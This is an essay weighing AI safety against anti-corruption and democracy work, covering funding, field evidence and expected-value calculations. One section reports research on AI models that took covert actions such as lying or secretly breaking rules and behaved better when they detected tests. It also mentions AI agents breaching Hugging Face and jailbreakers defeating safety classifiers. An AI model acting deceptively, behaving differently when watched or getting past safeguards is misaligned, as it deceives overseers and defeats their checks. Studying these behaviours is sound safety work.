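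People are harder to count. A September 2025 estimate put the number of full-time workers at AI safety organisations at about 1,100, up from 400 in 2022, with 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and advocacy. Readers found errors in both directions. A Berkeley centre listed with 10 technical staff had about 18, while perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed at a Cambridge centre did relevant work. The estimate also missed many academics and Chinese institutes. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, and the number working on many other AI risks in the tens. These counts are probably already out of date, since 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026.

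The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that someone who enters one of those smaller areas will generally do more good than one more technical safety researcher. He named AI-enabled coups and the preservation of democracy among the areas he considers unusually neglected. Technical researchers can train through fellowships, and AI companies may pay them around $1 million a year, including shares, whereas the other areas have almost no route in. He admits that this lack of routes also means those areas can't yet absorb many people.

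Hadshar's (2025) count in *Extreme power concentration* supports MacAskill on AI-enabled coups. She knew of only a few dozen people working on the danger that AI will concentrate power in a few hands, and even fewer doing so full time. She thinks the problem is too neglected for anyone to know how tractable it is. Her advice is more cautious than MacAskill's, though. She thinks badly executed plans could backfire, so most people should keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. MacAskill founded Forethought, the research group that produced the report on coups, so he is recommending his own field.

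Thousands of organisations work on democracy in general, and together they have more money than AI safety does, although very few people may be preparing democracies for advanced AI.

### Money for democracy

Griffin, Lobeck and colleagues (2024), in *Field in Focus*, estimated that American foundations gave between $2.7 billion and $3.4 billion a year to democracy work in 2021 and 2022. The main public database missed an average of 53 per cent of the money that ten foundations reported giving, so the researchers combined it with a survey and foundations' internal records. Their broad definition of democracy work includes voting rights and election administration, and 70 per cent of the funders who replied also counted social and racial justice.

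The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Much Is Philanthropy Spending Toward a More Perfect Union?* (2024) reports a much larger figure for 2022, $9.7 billion. This count adds donor-advised funds, which are accounts through which individuals give, and sponsors that handle money for other groups. It may count some dollars more than once as they pass between organizations. The largest giver was the Ford Foundation, which gave $1.2 billion over five years and has since announced another $60 million.

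On the narrower count, American foundations were giving roughly five times as much to democracy as donors worldwide gave to AI safety in 2025. If the 2026 forecasts are right, the ratio is now less than two. By this comparison, AI safety is no longer as neglected as it was when Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about people moving work away from it.

### Money against corruption

Governments and companies, rather than donors, pay for most work against corruption and fraud. Nobody has a reliable worldwide total for this spending. Britain's Serious Fraud Office costs roughly £100 million a year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) costs about $2 billion, but only part of that goes to enforcement.

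Financial institutions spend $206 billion a year complying with rules against financial crime, according to a 2023 estimate by the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions. The company sells compliance products, so it has reason to make the problem look large, and its figure covers money laundering and sanctions as well as corruption. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, these institutions still spend about ten times as much on compliance as donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

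Most of this money may achieve little. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that the rules against money laundering deprive criminals of less than 0.1 per cent of their money, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. His calculation relies on global estimates of criminal money, which are as unreliable as the corruption figures that U4 examined. It also leaves out crimes that the rules deterred. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a large budget solves the problem, since a bank may hire another thousand people just to fill in forms that the law requires.

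Enforcement can also weaken while the law stays in place. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act bars companies with ties to the United States from bribing foreign officials. In February 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to pause new investigations under the Act, and in June the department issued narrower guidelines that favour cases involving drug cartels, national security or harm to American companies. McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* found only one corporate case dated 2026 on the department's list, which had last been updated in July. The company, Scoular, had paid more than $400,000 in bribes to Mexican officials through customs brokers. The department still prosecutes individuals under the Act. By the summer of 2026, the SEC had brought no new foreign-bribery cases that year, according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Nephew's *A Year Later*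 (2026) argues that the pause, staff cuts and reversals on sanctions weakened American work against corruption.

A donor can't fix this by paying for more prosecutors. Other authorities have taken up some of the work. The European Union has adopted a new anti-corruption directive, and Britain's fraud office has reached its first settlement of this kind in several years. Private citizens can also help where the law lets them. Under the American False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf over fraud against public programmes and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The government recovered a record $6.8 billion under this law in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Law360's *How FCA, FCPA Risks Are Shifting As Feds Pull Back* (2026). Such fraud is also a Justice Department priority, so the record isn't due to whistleblowers alone. Still, a reform that pays people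 to report fraud probably depends less on who is in office than one that pays for an investigation unit.

### More money than people to spend it

In AI safety, money has begun to grow faster than the number of people who can use it. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post advertising jobs there, says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruiter has an obvious reason to make the jobs sound important, but Coefficient's behaviour is consistent with a shortage of staff time. A typical grant now requires active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation about a new institute meant to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient approved $10 million for it.

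Fast decisions make sense if dangerous AI could arrive within a few years, but they leave little time to find out whether one grant worked before making the next. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, built a rough model of what happens if founders and foundations turn their shares in AI companies into donations. Annual funding in 2028 rises to 31 times its 2025 level, but responsible spending rises to only about four times that level. This is one person's scenario, and its 2025 baseline of $220 million is well below what Coefficient alone committed. Still, it is plausible that funding would grow faster than responsible spending, because people need years of training before they can run a good research team, and higher salaries don't shorten that by much.

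A skilled person may therefore now add more than a donor. Some evidence on training supports this. An assessment of ML4Good, which runs one-week courses in AI safety, covered 340 former participants, of whom about 186 now work in the field. By participants' own estimates, about half of that work would not be happening without the course, which puts the cost at around £9,000 for each additional full-time worker. But people who give up a week for such a course are already keen, and they may overstate its effect when they estimate what they would have done otherwise. The figure also doesn't measure what the additional workers achieve.

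### Audits in Java and Brazil

Corruption researchers, by contrast, can often measure the harm itself. For *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied 608 villages in Java that were about to build roads with public money. He told a random selection of them beforehand that government auditors would certainly inspect the project. In other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent.

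Olken measured the missing money by comparing what each village claimed its road had cost with his own estimate. He sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used, collected prices from local suppliers, and asked villagers what the workers had earned. The certainty of an audit cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 per cent to 19, which saved around $700 on a road costing about $9,000. He estimated that the audits were worth more than they cost.

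Some officials adapted, and more of their relatives got jobs on roads that faced an audit, perhaps because nepotism is harder to detect than missing gravel. Olken also tried getting more villagers to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but this had little effect on average. It reduced theft from wages, which individual workers could notice, but not theft of materials, which belonged to everyone.

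Brazil's audit lottery provides evidence on a much larger scale. Some municipalities were drawn more than once, so Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan could compare places with a past audit to places having their first. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), which covers nearly 2,000 municipalities, they found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made legal action against the local government about 20 per cent more likely. They attribute most of the reduction to mayors' fear of prosecution rather than of losing an election.

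The 8 per cent effect of a past audit is small, and the threat of a future audit seems to work better. Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig (2018) studied an experiment in which the Brazilian government temporarily raised some municipalities' yearly risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of irregular purchases fell by about 15 percentage points, but health services did not measurably improve over the period they studied.

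### Telling voters

If audits are useful partly because they frighten politicians, telling voters the findings should help too. An earlier study by Ferraz and Finan suggests that it does. Where auditors had found at least two corrupt violations and published them before Brazil's 2004 election, the mayor's chance of re-election fell by about 7 percentage points, and by more in places with a local radio station.

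The Metaketa initiative tested whether this holds elsewhere. Separate research teams planned seven trials in six countries, agreed on common measures, and registered the joint analysis before anyone saw the data. The Indian trial never took place. In the other six, some voters received information about their politicians' performance shortly before an election. Voters in Mexico, for example, learned how much local money had been misspent, and voters in one of the Ugandan trials received audit results by text message. Across the six trials, Thad Dunning and colleagues (*Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, 2019) found no overall effect on how people voted or whether they voted.

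This result deserves more weight than any single success, because the teams could not hide a failure or choose a favourable measure afterwards. Donors who pay for leaflets about corrupt politicians should therefore expect them to achieve very little. Stronger campaigns could still work. Brazil's audits reached whole towns through the radio, so people could discuss the findings and rival politicians could use them, whereas many Metaketa voters got a private leaflet or message.

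### Where everyone expects a bribe

*Why Anticorruption Reforms Fail* (Persson, Rothstein and Teorell, 2013) gives a more general reason why reforms disappoint. Most reformers treat corruption as a principal–agent problem, assuming that someone at the top wants honest officials and lacks only information and punishments. In a country where corruption is normal, that person may not exist. For example, the minister and the police who should arrest him might both take bribes, and the citizens who should vote him out might have relatives on his payroll.

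Most of the people the three political scientists interviewed in Kenya and Uganda condemned corruption and understood the damage it does. They took part in it anyway because refusing alone would hurt them badly and change nothing. That makes corruption a collective action problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else does.

In an invented example, an official who refuses bribes gains 10 × *s*, where *s* is the share of colleagues who also refuse, because honest colleagues protect and promote one another. An official who takes bribes gains 4. Officials therefore gain more by being honest only if more than 40 per cent of their colleagues are honest. If a campaign raises the honest share from 10 to 30 per cent, its effect will fade, because the newly honest officials would still gain more by taking bribes again. If it raises the share to 50 per cent, honesty will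 keep spreading without further effort. Extra money would achieve nothing lasting if spent on small reforms but might achieve a great deal if spent on one large push, so the average result of past reforms would be a poor guide to either.

On this view, publicity about corruption can do harm by showing people how many others are corrupt. Nic Cheeseman and Caryn Peiffer tested this in *The Curse of Good Intentions* (2022) by showing Lagos residents different anti-corruption messages and then having them play a game for real money in which they could pay a bribe. None of the messages reliably made people more honest, and several made them more likely to bribe, especially people who already thought corruption was everywhere.

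Heather Marquette and Peiffer object that the theory still overlooks how often bribes solve a real problem. A parent who pays a nurse to get a sick child seen needs a hospital with enough beds, and is not waiting for others to become honest. The Java and Brazil results also count against the conclusion that reform is hopeless in corrupt countries, since bribery was common in both. But those audits were backed by a central agency willing to send auditors and able to protect them, which Persson and her colleagues think is usually missing. A donor can learn from the trials what audits do once such an agency exists, but hardly anything about how to create one.

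### Changing how partisans feel

The Strengthening Democracy Challenge invited academics and activists to submit short online treatments that might reduce hostility between Republicans and Democrats. The organisers chose 25 of the 252 proposals and tested them on 32,059 Americans. One was a video in which strangers with opposing political views get to know each other.

Jan Voelkel and colleagues published *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* in 2024. Of the 25 treatments, 23 made people dislike the other party less, by up to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring court rulings to help one's own party, by at most 5.8 points. Five reduced support for political violence, by at most 2.8 points.

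So the two attitudes mostly did not change together, as in the experiments by David Broockman and his colleagues. Treatments that addressed democracy directly, for instance by showing people that the other side was less hostile to it than they had thought, were among the most effective at reducing undemocratic attitudes. If the main harm of polarisation is that voters forgive leaders who break the rules, a programme that only makes people friendlier may not reduce that harm.

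The effects also shrank when Voelkel and his colleagues contacted participants again about two weeks later. In *Why depolarization is hard* (2025), Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood pooled results for 77 treatments from 25 studies. The average treatment reduced dislike by 5.4 points, and that effect decayed within two weeks. They then tried giving people several treatments at once or repeating them, but neither approach made the effect substantially larger or longer-lasting. Nobody has shown that a treatment of this sort changed an election or stopped a politician from attacking the courts. Holliday and his co-authors conclude that lasting change will require changing how political leaders behave and what they gain from conflict.

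### What safety researchers can measure

AI safety experiments can also produce clear results, and some of the effects are much larger. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to consult written principles against deception before acting. They then counted covert actions, such as lying about a task or secretly breaking a rule, across more than 180 test situations. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other.

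A thirtyfold reduction would be a very good result in anti-corruption work. But after training, the models also detected more often that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that they behaved better when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only when the models detect a test. About ten months later, agents running on newer OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The breach shows that a low rate in one set of tests guarantees little about other models in other situations. It doesn't prove that the training failed, because those agents had fewer safeguards than the public versions.

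Work against misuse has also produced measurable results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic researchers built to read a model's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The model refused only slightly more harmless requests, but it needed about 24 per cent more computing. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system, four people got through all eight levels within days. An audit that stops a third of theft saves a third of the money, but one success may be enough for a terrorist, so a filter that stops 95 per cent of attempts may only delay someone who can try a hundred times.

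### Laws passed

AI safety campaigners can also cite new laws. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed its law on large developers in 2025, and New York followed at the end of that year. Donors and volunteers helped get at least the two American laws passed, so extra policy work can evidently change what legislatures do.

The laws' effects are much harder to measure. California's fine is at most $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for companies that raise billions. Apart from reporting incidents, developers mainly have to publish their safety plans. Measuring the effect would require knowing which precautions companies would have skipped without the law, and companies had already voluntarily promised many of them. A law's effect also depends on enforcement. For example, corporate foreign-bribery cases under an American statute have fallen, though the statute is still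 in force.

### Why nobody can measure the fall in risk

A fall in deceptive answers or a rise in the number of laws doesn't show how far the chance of a catastrophe has fallen. Olken could compare hundreds of villages because each built its own road, but there is only one world to study. If a safety programme cut the chance of catastrophe this century from 10 per cent to 5, researchers would need to watch more than 400 centuries with the programme and another 400 without it to detect the change by the usual statistical standards.

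The case for AI safety work has to rest on observable evidence, and each step of the argument may fail. In Joe Carlsmith's argument, training against deception should make deployed systems less likely to seek power in harmful ways, but only if the training still works on much more capable models, companies use it, and the models have not simply learned to recognise tests. Companies may also respond to better safeguards by releasing more dangerous systems sooner.

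Some people think safety work could have increased the danger. Michael Nielsen argues that alignment makes AI easier to sell, and a well-known example supports his argument. Paul Christiano and others developed a way to train AI from human judgements, partly to make it safer. In 2022 OpenAI used this method to produce a model whose answers people preferred to GPT-3's, although the new model was more than a hundred times smaller. The method then helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, and ChatGPT set off a race among companies.

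Christiano replied in 2023 that others would soon have developed something similar, so the method brought advanced AI forward only a little, while safety researchers needed it as a foundation for later work. This is plausible but can't be tested. Richard Ren and colleagues found a related problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). Models' scores on many popular safety tests rose closely with their scores on tests of general ability, so a researcher could improve a "safety" score just by building a more capable model. This objection applies less to work on securing a model's files or investigating accidents, because that work adds little to what the model can do.

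### Small certain effects and large unknown ones

Reformers can thus show that they reduce fairly modest harms, for example by saving $700 on a village road. AI safety researchers may be reducing the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody has measured by how much. Their effect could be large, small or even negative, and we can't infer which from the size of the danger.

This difference depends more on the kind of work than on the cause. Someone who strengthens a constitutional court to prevent a dictatorship in thirty years has no more proof of success than an alignment researcher, while an engineer who cuts off a test environment's internet access can confirm that the next AI agent stays inside. In both fields, the evidence is best for work on small, frequent failures, which are rarely the ones that would do the most damage.

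A donor who insists on measured results would probably fund neither problem. 80,000 Hours cites charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000, using methods tested in repeated trials. No anti-corruption programme has comparable evidence of lives saved per dollar. A donor who chooses anti-corruption work over these charities has to believe that better institutions bring benefits that the trials don't measure. People who give to AI safety make the same kind of judgement.

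## Do the two compete, and how do they rank on one scale?

Work on corruption and work on AI safety compete for money and working time, because a dollar or a year spent on one can't be spent on the other. Most of the public argument has been about whether they compete for attention, and there is little evidence that they do. A donor who has to compare two unmeasured benefits might prefer not to rank the problems, which would be reasonable if effort on one took nothing away from the other.

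### Attention

The usual complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* criticises. The economist Daron Acemoglu wanted people to recognise AI's present harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence", a line Scott Alexander quotes in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Someone who thinks corruption deserves that attention could make the same complaint.

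Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content rather than tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

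The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

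These are good experiments, but they measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and months of news coverage might have a different effect. They also compared AI's future harms with its present ones. Participants in at least one experiment rated the importance of other social issues, but the article doesn't report whether fear of AI makes people care less about corruption.

A 2023 analysis looked for evidence outside the laboratory that warnings of extinction from well-known scientists and executives that spring had distracted people from AI's present harms. Its author works in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people who worry about extinction. President Biden's AI order that autumn still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software.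 It was the group's largest grant from Ford so far. Internet searches for most present harms, and for the people who campaign against them, held steady or rose, although interest in copyright may have suffered. There was one sign of crowding out at Britain's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. None of this evidence proves much on its own, and some of the grants and policies may have been in preparation before the warnings.

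Arvind Narayanan, who argued that AI is a normal technology, used to believe in the distraction effect. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He had also feared the two camps of campaigners would hinder each other, but now thought each had benefited from the other's work.

### Which worries compete?

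In Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander asked why people complain about distraction so much more with AI than with anything else. He imagined someone saying that we should worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war, or about police who fake evidence instead of police brutality, which hardly anybody does. Economists would call the two worries about the police complements, because each makes people readier to believe the other. Worries about unrelated subjects mostly don't affect each other, although in theory they compete for the same newspaper space. Alexander struggled to think of any real substitutes, where more of one worry means less of the other.

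He also expected that if donors who fear extinction gave up on AI, they would fund work on nuclear war or pandemics rather than unemployment, because extinction is what they care about. By the same reasoning, anti-corruption groups would gain little by persuading these donors to abandon AI safety. But Alexander was reasoning from examples rather than data, and his point applies best to donors with a fixed cause. It applies less well to a finance ministry, which pays for both fraud prosecutors and AI testers, or to a legislature, which has limited time to pass laws on either.

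Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that claims of distraction are usually false, but he makes an exception for politics, where opponents who hear five arguments often attack the weakest and ignore the rest. He also thinks that campaigns against AI bias have mostly undermined warnings about catastrophe, rather than the reverse, because the American right came to associate the word "safety" with those campaigns and stopped listening to the warnings. If he is right, people who want to combine AI safety with institutional reform should be careful how they do it. A rule on auditing AI companies might attract votes from both parties, but lose half of them if its sponsors attach it to a fight over campaign finance.

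Some campaigners have stopped leading with extinction anyway. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. They showed each person four messages at a time, 15 times over, and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. Because people had to choose, the results show which messages they prefer but not how many would act on them. The researchers come from campaigning and policy groups that want the public to demand rules on AI, and they did not test a message about corruption. Still, extinction ranked so low that it is unlikely to be using up much of the public's concern.

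The same article suggests that worries about AI and about institutions may go together. In surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, people on lower incomes were more worried about AI. Other research has found that poorer people also trust institutions less. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that many people regard AI as part of a system that already works against them. That inference is plausible, but it combines two sets of surveys and does not show that the same people hold both views.

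Public concern therefore gives little reason to rank the problems, but career choices and budgets that could go to either problem do require a ranking. In 2025 the career advice organization 80,000 Hours decided that its staff could not do everything well and moved most of its new work to AI. A foundation with a general remit, or a lawyer choosing a first job, faces the same decision on a smaller scale.

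### The formula

People who compare problems in this way often use a formula:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed an informal version around 2013. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a version with exact units and calls tractability "solvability".

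| Factor | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How much good it would do to solve the problem | Good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved |
| Tractability | How much of the problem extra resources would solve | Percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How much difference one dollar makes to the total resources | Percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

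Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. For work, the result can be the good done per extra person instead.

A hypothetical problem kills a million people a year and receives $1 billion a year. Solving 1 per cent of it would save 10,000 lives, and a 1 per cent increase in spending would solve 0.1 per cent of it. An extra $1 million is a 0.1 per cent increase, so it would save 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 lives, at $10,000 each. If the problem received $10 billion instead and the other two factors stayed the same, each life would cost $100,000 to save.

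Some critics find the three factors clumsy and would rather estimate directly what the next dollar achieves. They have a point. Neglectedness matters only because people usually take the best opportunities first, so later money tends to achieve less. Where someone has measured the next dollar's effect, as with some village audits, that measurement is better than the formula, which is meant for problems where nobody has measured it.

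It is also easy to misuse. A well-chosen narrow problem nearly always scores higher than a broad one, so "hidden loyalties in AI models" will rank above "corruption", and "bribes in hospital purchasing" may rank above "AI safety". Scale and resources must also be measured for the same problem. Anyone who counts all the money banks spend on compliance will conclude that work on corruption is already well funded, even if most of that money only pays for paperwork. 80,000 Hours prefers to count only spending aimed at the problem, and to lower the tractability score where other people's work has already used up the easy opportunities.

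The organisation's scores can imply that work on one problem does 10,000 times as much good as work on another. It doesn't believe the differences are that large, partly because a very high score is often the result of an unnoticed mistake. It is fairly confident in a ranking only when one problem comes out at least a hundred times better, and it treats a gap of about thirty times or less as a close call.

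### A billion dollars, spent either way

Suppose, for illustration, that someone has an extra $1 billion, and that spending it on fighting corruption would save L = 200,000 lives. That is $5,000 per life, which is generous to corruption work because it is close to what the best health charities achieve.

Suppose that AI will kill all 8.2 billion people with probability p, and that spending the same $1 billion on AI safety would remove a fraction f of that risk. The expected number of lives saved is then f × p × 8.2 billion. The two uses of the money are equally good when

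f = L ÷ (p × 8.2 billion)

| Chance that AI kills everyone (p) | Share of that risk $1 billion must remove to match 200,000 lives (f) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024% |
| 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.38% | 0.64% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 24% |

The second and third rows use the median answers of AI researchers and superforecasters, respectively. The researchers' 5 per cent also includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

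In every row, f × p equals 200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 41,000, so the required absolute reduction in risk is the same. AI safety ranks higher if $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by more than that. The smaller someone thinks the danger is, the larger the share of it they must believe safety work removes to rank AI safety higher.

Nobody knows what share of the remaining risk an extra $1 billion would remove, but suppose each doubling of AI safety funding removes 1 per cent. Donors expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, so an extra $1 billion is about 0.62 of a doubling on a logarithmic scale and would remove about 0.62 per cent. If p is 5 per cent, AI safety then does about 13 times as much good as the anti-corruption work. If p is 0.38 per cent, the two are almost exactly equal, and if it is 0.1 per cent, the anti-corruption work does about four times as much good.

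If a doubling removes only 0.01 per cent of the risk, because skilled staff are scarce or the methods fail on more capable models, the first of these results reverses and corruption ranks higher even when p is 10 per cent. The ranking depends on f as much as on p, and there is even less evidence about f, but arguments about ranking usually concentrate on p.

People who work on AI safety don't always adjust when p changes. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Others told him to carry on for the sake of the remaining 1 per cent. But if someone's estimate of p falls from near certainty to 1 per cent, the work becomes about a hundred times less valuable, and they should check whether something else now does more good, even though 1 per cent of an enormous loss is still enormous.

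L is also uncertain. The figure of 200,000 is based on the cost of saving lives one at a time, but the worst harm from bad government comes in catastrophes like China's Great Famine, which killed perhaps 30 million people. If $1 billion spent on courts and a free press lowered the chance of one such famine by one percentage point, it would save 300,000 lives on average, though no trial could confirm an effect like that.

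### When reform also makes AI safer

So far the calculation treats the two kinds of work as separate. Let the anti-corruption money also remove a fraction g of the AI risk, for example because it strengthens whistleblower laws that cover AI companies. It then saves L lives plus g × p × 8.2 billion, and it wins when

f − g < L ÷ (p × 8.2 billion)

The right-hand side is the break-even value from the table. With p at 5 per cent and f at 0.62 per cent, g has to be more than about 0.57 per cent. A person who accepts these figures can therefore put anti-corruption work first only if it makes AI safer by more than nine-tenths as much as direct safety work does. The 200,000 lives hardly affect the result.

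Some reforms might meet that standard. A law that lets engineers report a dangerous model without losing their jobs is both institutional reform and AI safety work, and its g could be larger than the f of many research grants. Stopping bribes for building permits has a g close to zero. An anti-corruption campaign usually includes both kinds of work, which is another reason to compare particular projects instead of whole causes.

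Broader effects are possible too. In an old forum discussion, one participant accepted that existential risk mattered more than anything else because the universe might hold an astronomical number of future people, but doubted that giving to charities devoted to existential risk was the best way to reduce it. The participant argued that political instability drives groups to race for powerful technology, so stable politics makes everyone safer. That may be true, but nobody has estimated how much a given amount of stability improves safety. Also, g can be negative, because a more honest and efficient government might build dangerous AI sooner.

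AI safety work can also reduce institutional harm. If it prevents some AI-enabled tyranny, it saves lives that would otherwise count as victims of bad institutions, and a fair calculation includes those lives among the benefits of AI safety work.

### Future generations and distant deaths

The calculation includes only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent future births. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if humanity would otherwise continue at that rate for a thousand years, extinction would prevent another 130 billion lives. If those lives count equally with present ones, the break-even share at p = 0.1 per cent falls from 2.4 per cent to about 0.14 per cent, and over a million years it would be negligible.

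Philosophers disagree about whether to count these people. Some think that preventing someone from existing harms nobody, so they keep the figure at 8.2 billion. Others think a life matters equally whenever it is lived. Even they should not credit AI safety with all the future value, because the people reformers save today may have descendants, and a good constitution can last for centuries.

The scoring table from 80,000 Hours, which takes the long-term view, shows how much this choice can matter. It treats a 0.01 per cent reduction in the risk of extinction as equal in value to raising world output by $1 trillion every year. If corruption and fraud destroy $3 trillion a year, ending both would be worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 0.03 per cent. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5 per cent would then rate AI as a problem more than 150 times as large as corruption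 and fraud. The organisation warns that these exchange rates are extremely uncertain and that the table does not fully reflect its latest thinking. People with other values can use the same formula with a different measure of scale.

Discounting works in the opposite direction. Economists usually give later benefits less weight, often by a few per cent a year. At 3 per cent, a death thirty years from now counts for about 41 per cent of a death today, so an AI catastrophe in thirty years would need a break-even share about two and a half times as high as the one in the table. Discounting makes sense for money, which people can invest, but it is harder to defend for lives, since a child who dies in 2056 loses as much as one who dies now. It also makes little difference to someone who expects the danger within five years, because the same rate reduces the weight by only about 14 per cent over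 that time.

### Small chances

Another objection is that this kind of arithmetic lets enormous stakes justify anything. In a story by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal an astronomical reward in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance he gives the promise of being true, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh it. Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, has the mugger use research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential instead.

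A catastrophe with a 5 per cent chance of happening is far more likely than the mugger keeping his promise. People buy insurance against much less likely events, and airlines would never accept even a 0.1 per cent risk. But the chance that a particular donation prevents the catastrophe is tiny. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 41,000, then $1,000 lowers it by about 1 in 41 billion.

Ignoring any chance below one in a million doesn't favour institutional work over AI safety in general, although it does favour work with frequent and visible results, such as auditing roads. Under this rule, most people shouldn't vote in national elections or contribute to a constitutional court's defence. A million small donors would each be right to give nothing, although together they would have provided a billion dollars and a reduction in risk large enough to count.

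### Estimates nobody has checked

Karnofsky worried about poor evidence rather than small probabilities. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A rough estimate of how much good a charity does is like the three reviews, and he thought donors should adjust it towards what they would expect of a typical charity.

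His example of how to do this comes from BeerAdvocate, a website that adds ten imaginary reviews, each at the average rating of 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

For charities, Karnofsky used a general version that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had worked out at GiveWell's request. A donor starts with a prior, meaning what they would expect before seeing the estimate. If s₀ is the spread of the prior and s is the likely error in the estimate, then

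adjusted value = (prior ÷ s₀² + estimate ÷ s²) ÷ (1 ÷ s₀² + 1 ÷ s²)

The less reliable the estimate, the larger s is and the closer the result stays to the prior.

This can reverse the earlier ranking. Suppose a donor expects $1 billion to save 100,000 lives in a typical good cause, with a spread of 100,000. If the estimate for anti-corruption work is 200,000 lives, with a likely error of 100,000, the adjusted value is 150,000. For AI safety, p = 5 per cent and f = 0.62 per cent give an estimate of about 2.5 million lives. If the likely error is also 2.5 million, the adjusted value is about 104,000. Anti-corruption work then ranks higher, although its original estimate was less than a tenth as large.

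However, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. The calculation assumes a bell curve, on which a project 25 times as good as average practically never occurs. If donors believe that the best projects are many times better than typical ones, they should apply the formula to the logarithms of the figures, as Karnofsky allowed. If typical projects vary by a factor of about three, and the anti-corruption estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and the AI estimate by a factor of ten, the adjusted middle values are about 170,000 lives for anti-corruption work and 190,000 for AI safety. The correction therefore matters a great deal with either prior, but these values are too close to settle which cause ranks higher.

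Karnofsky also argued that the more Pascal's mugger promises without evidence, the less Pascal should pay. If the prior is centred on zero with a spread of 1, and a claimed benefit of X has a likely error as large as X, the benefit's adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. In reply to a critic, Karnofsky agreed that this doesn't rule out charities that work on existential risk. A very large potential benefit doesn't disqualify a project, though it isn't enough to show that the project is good.

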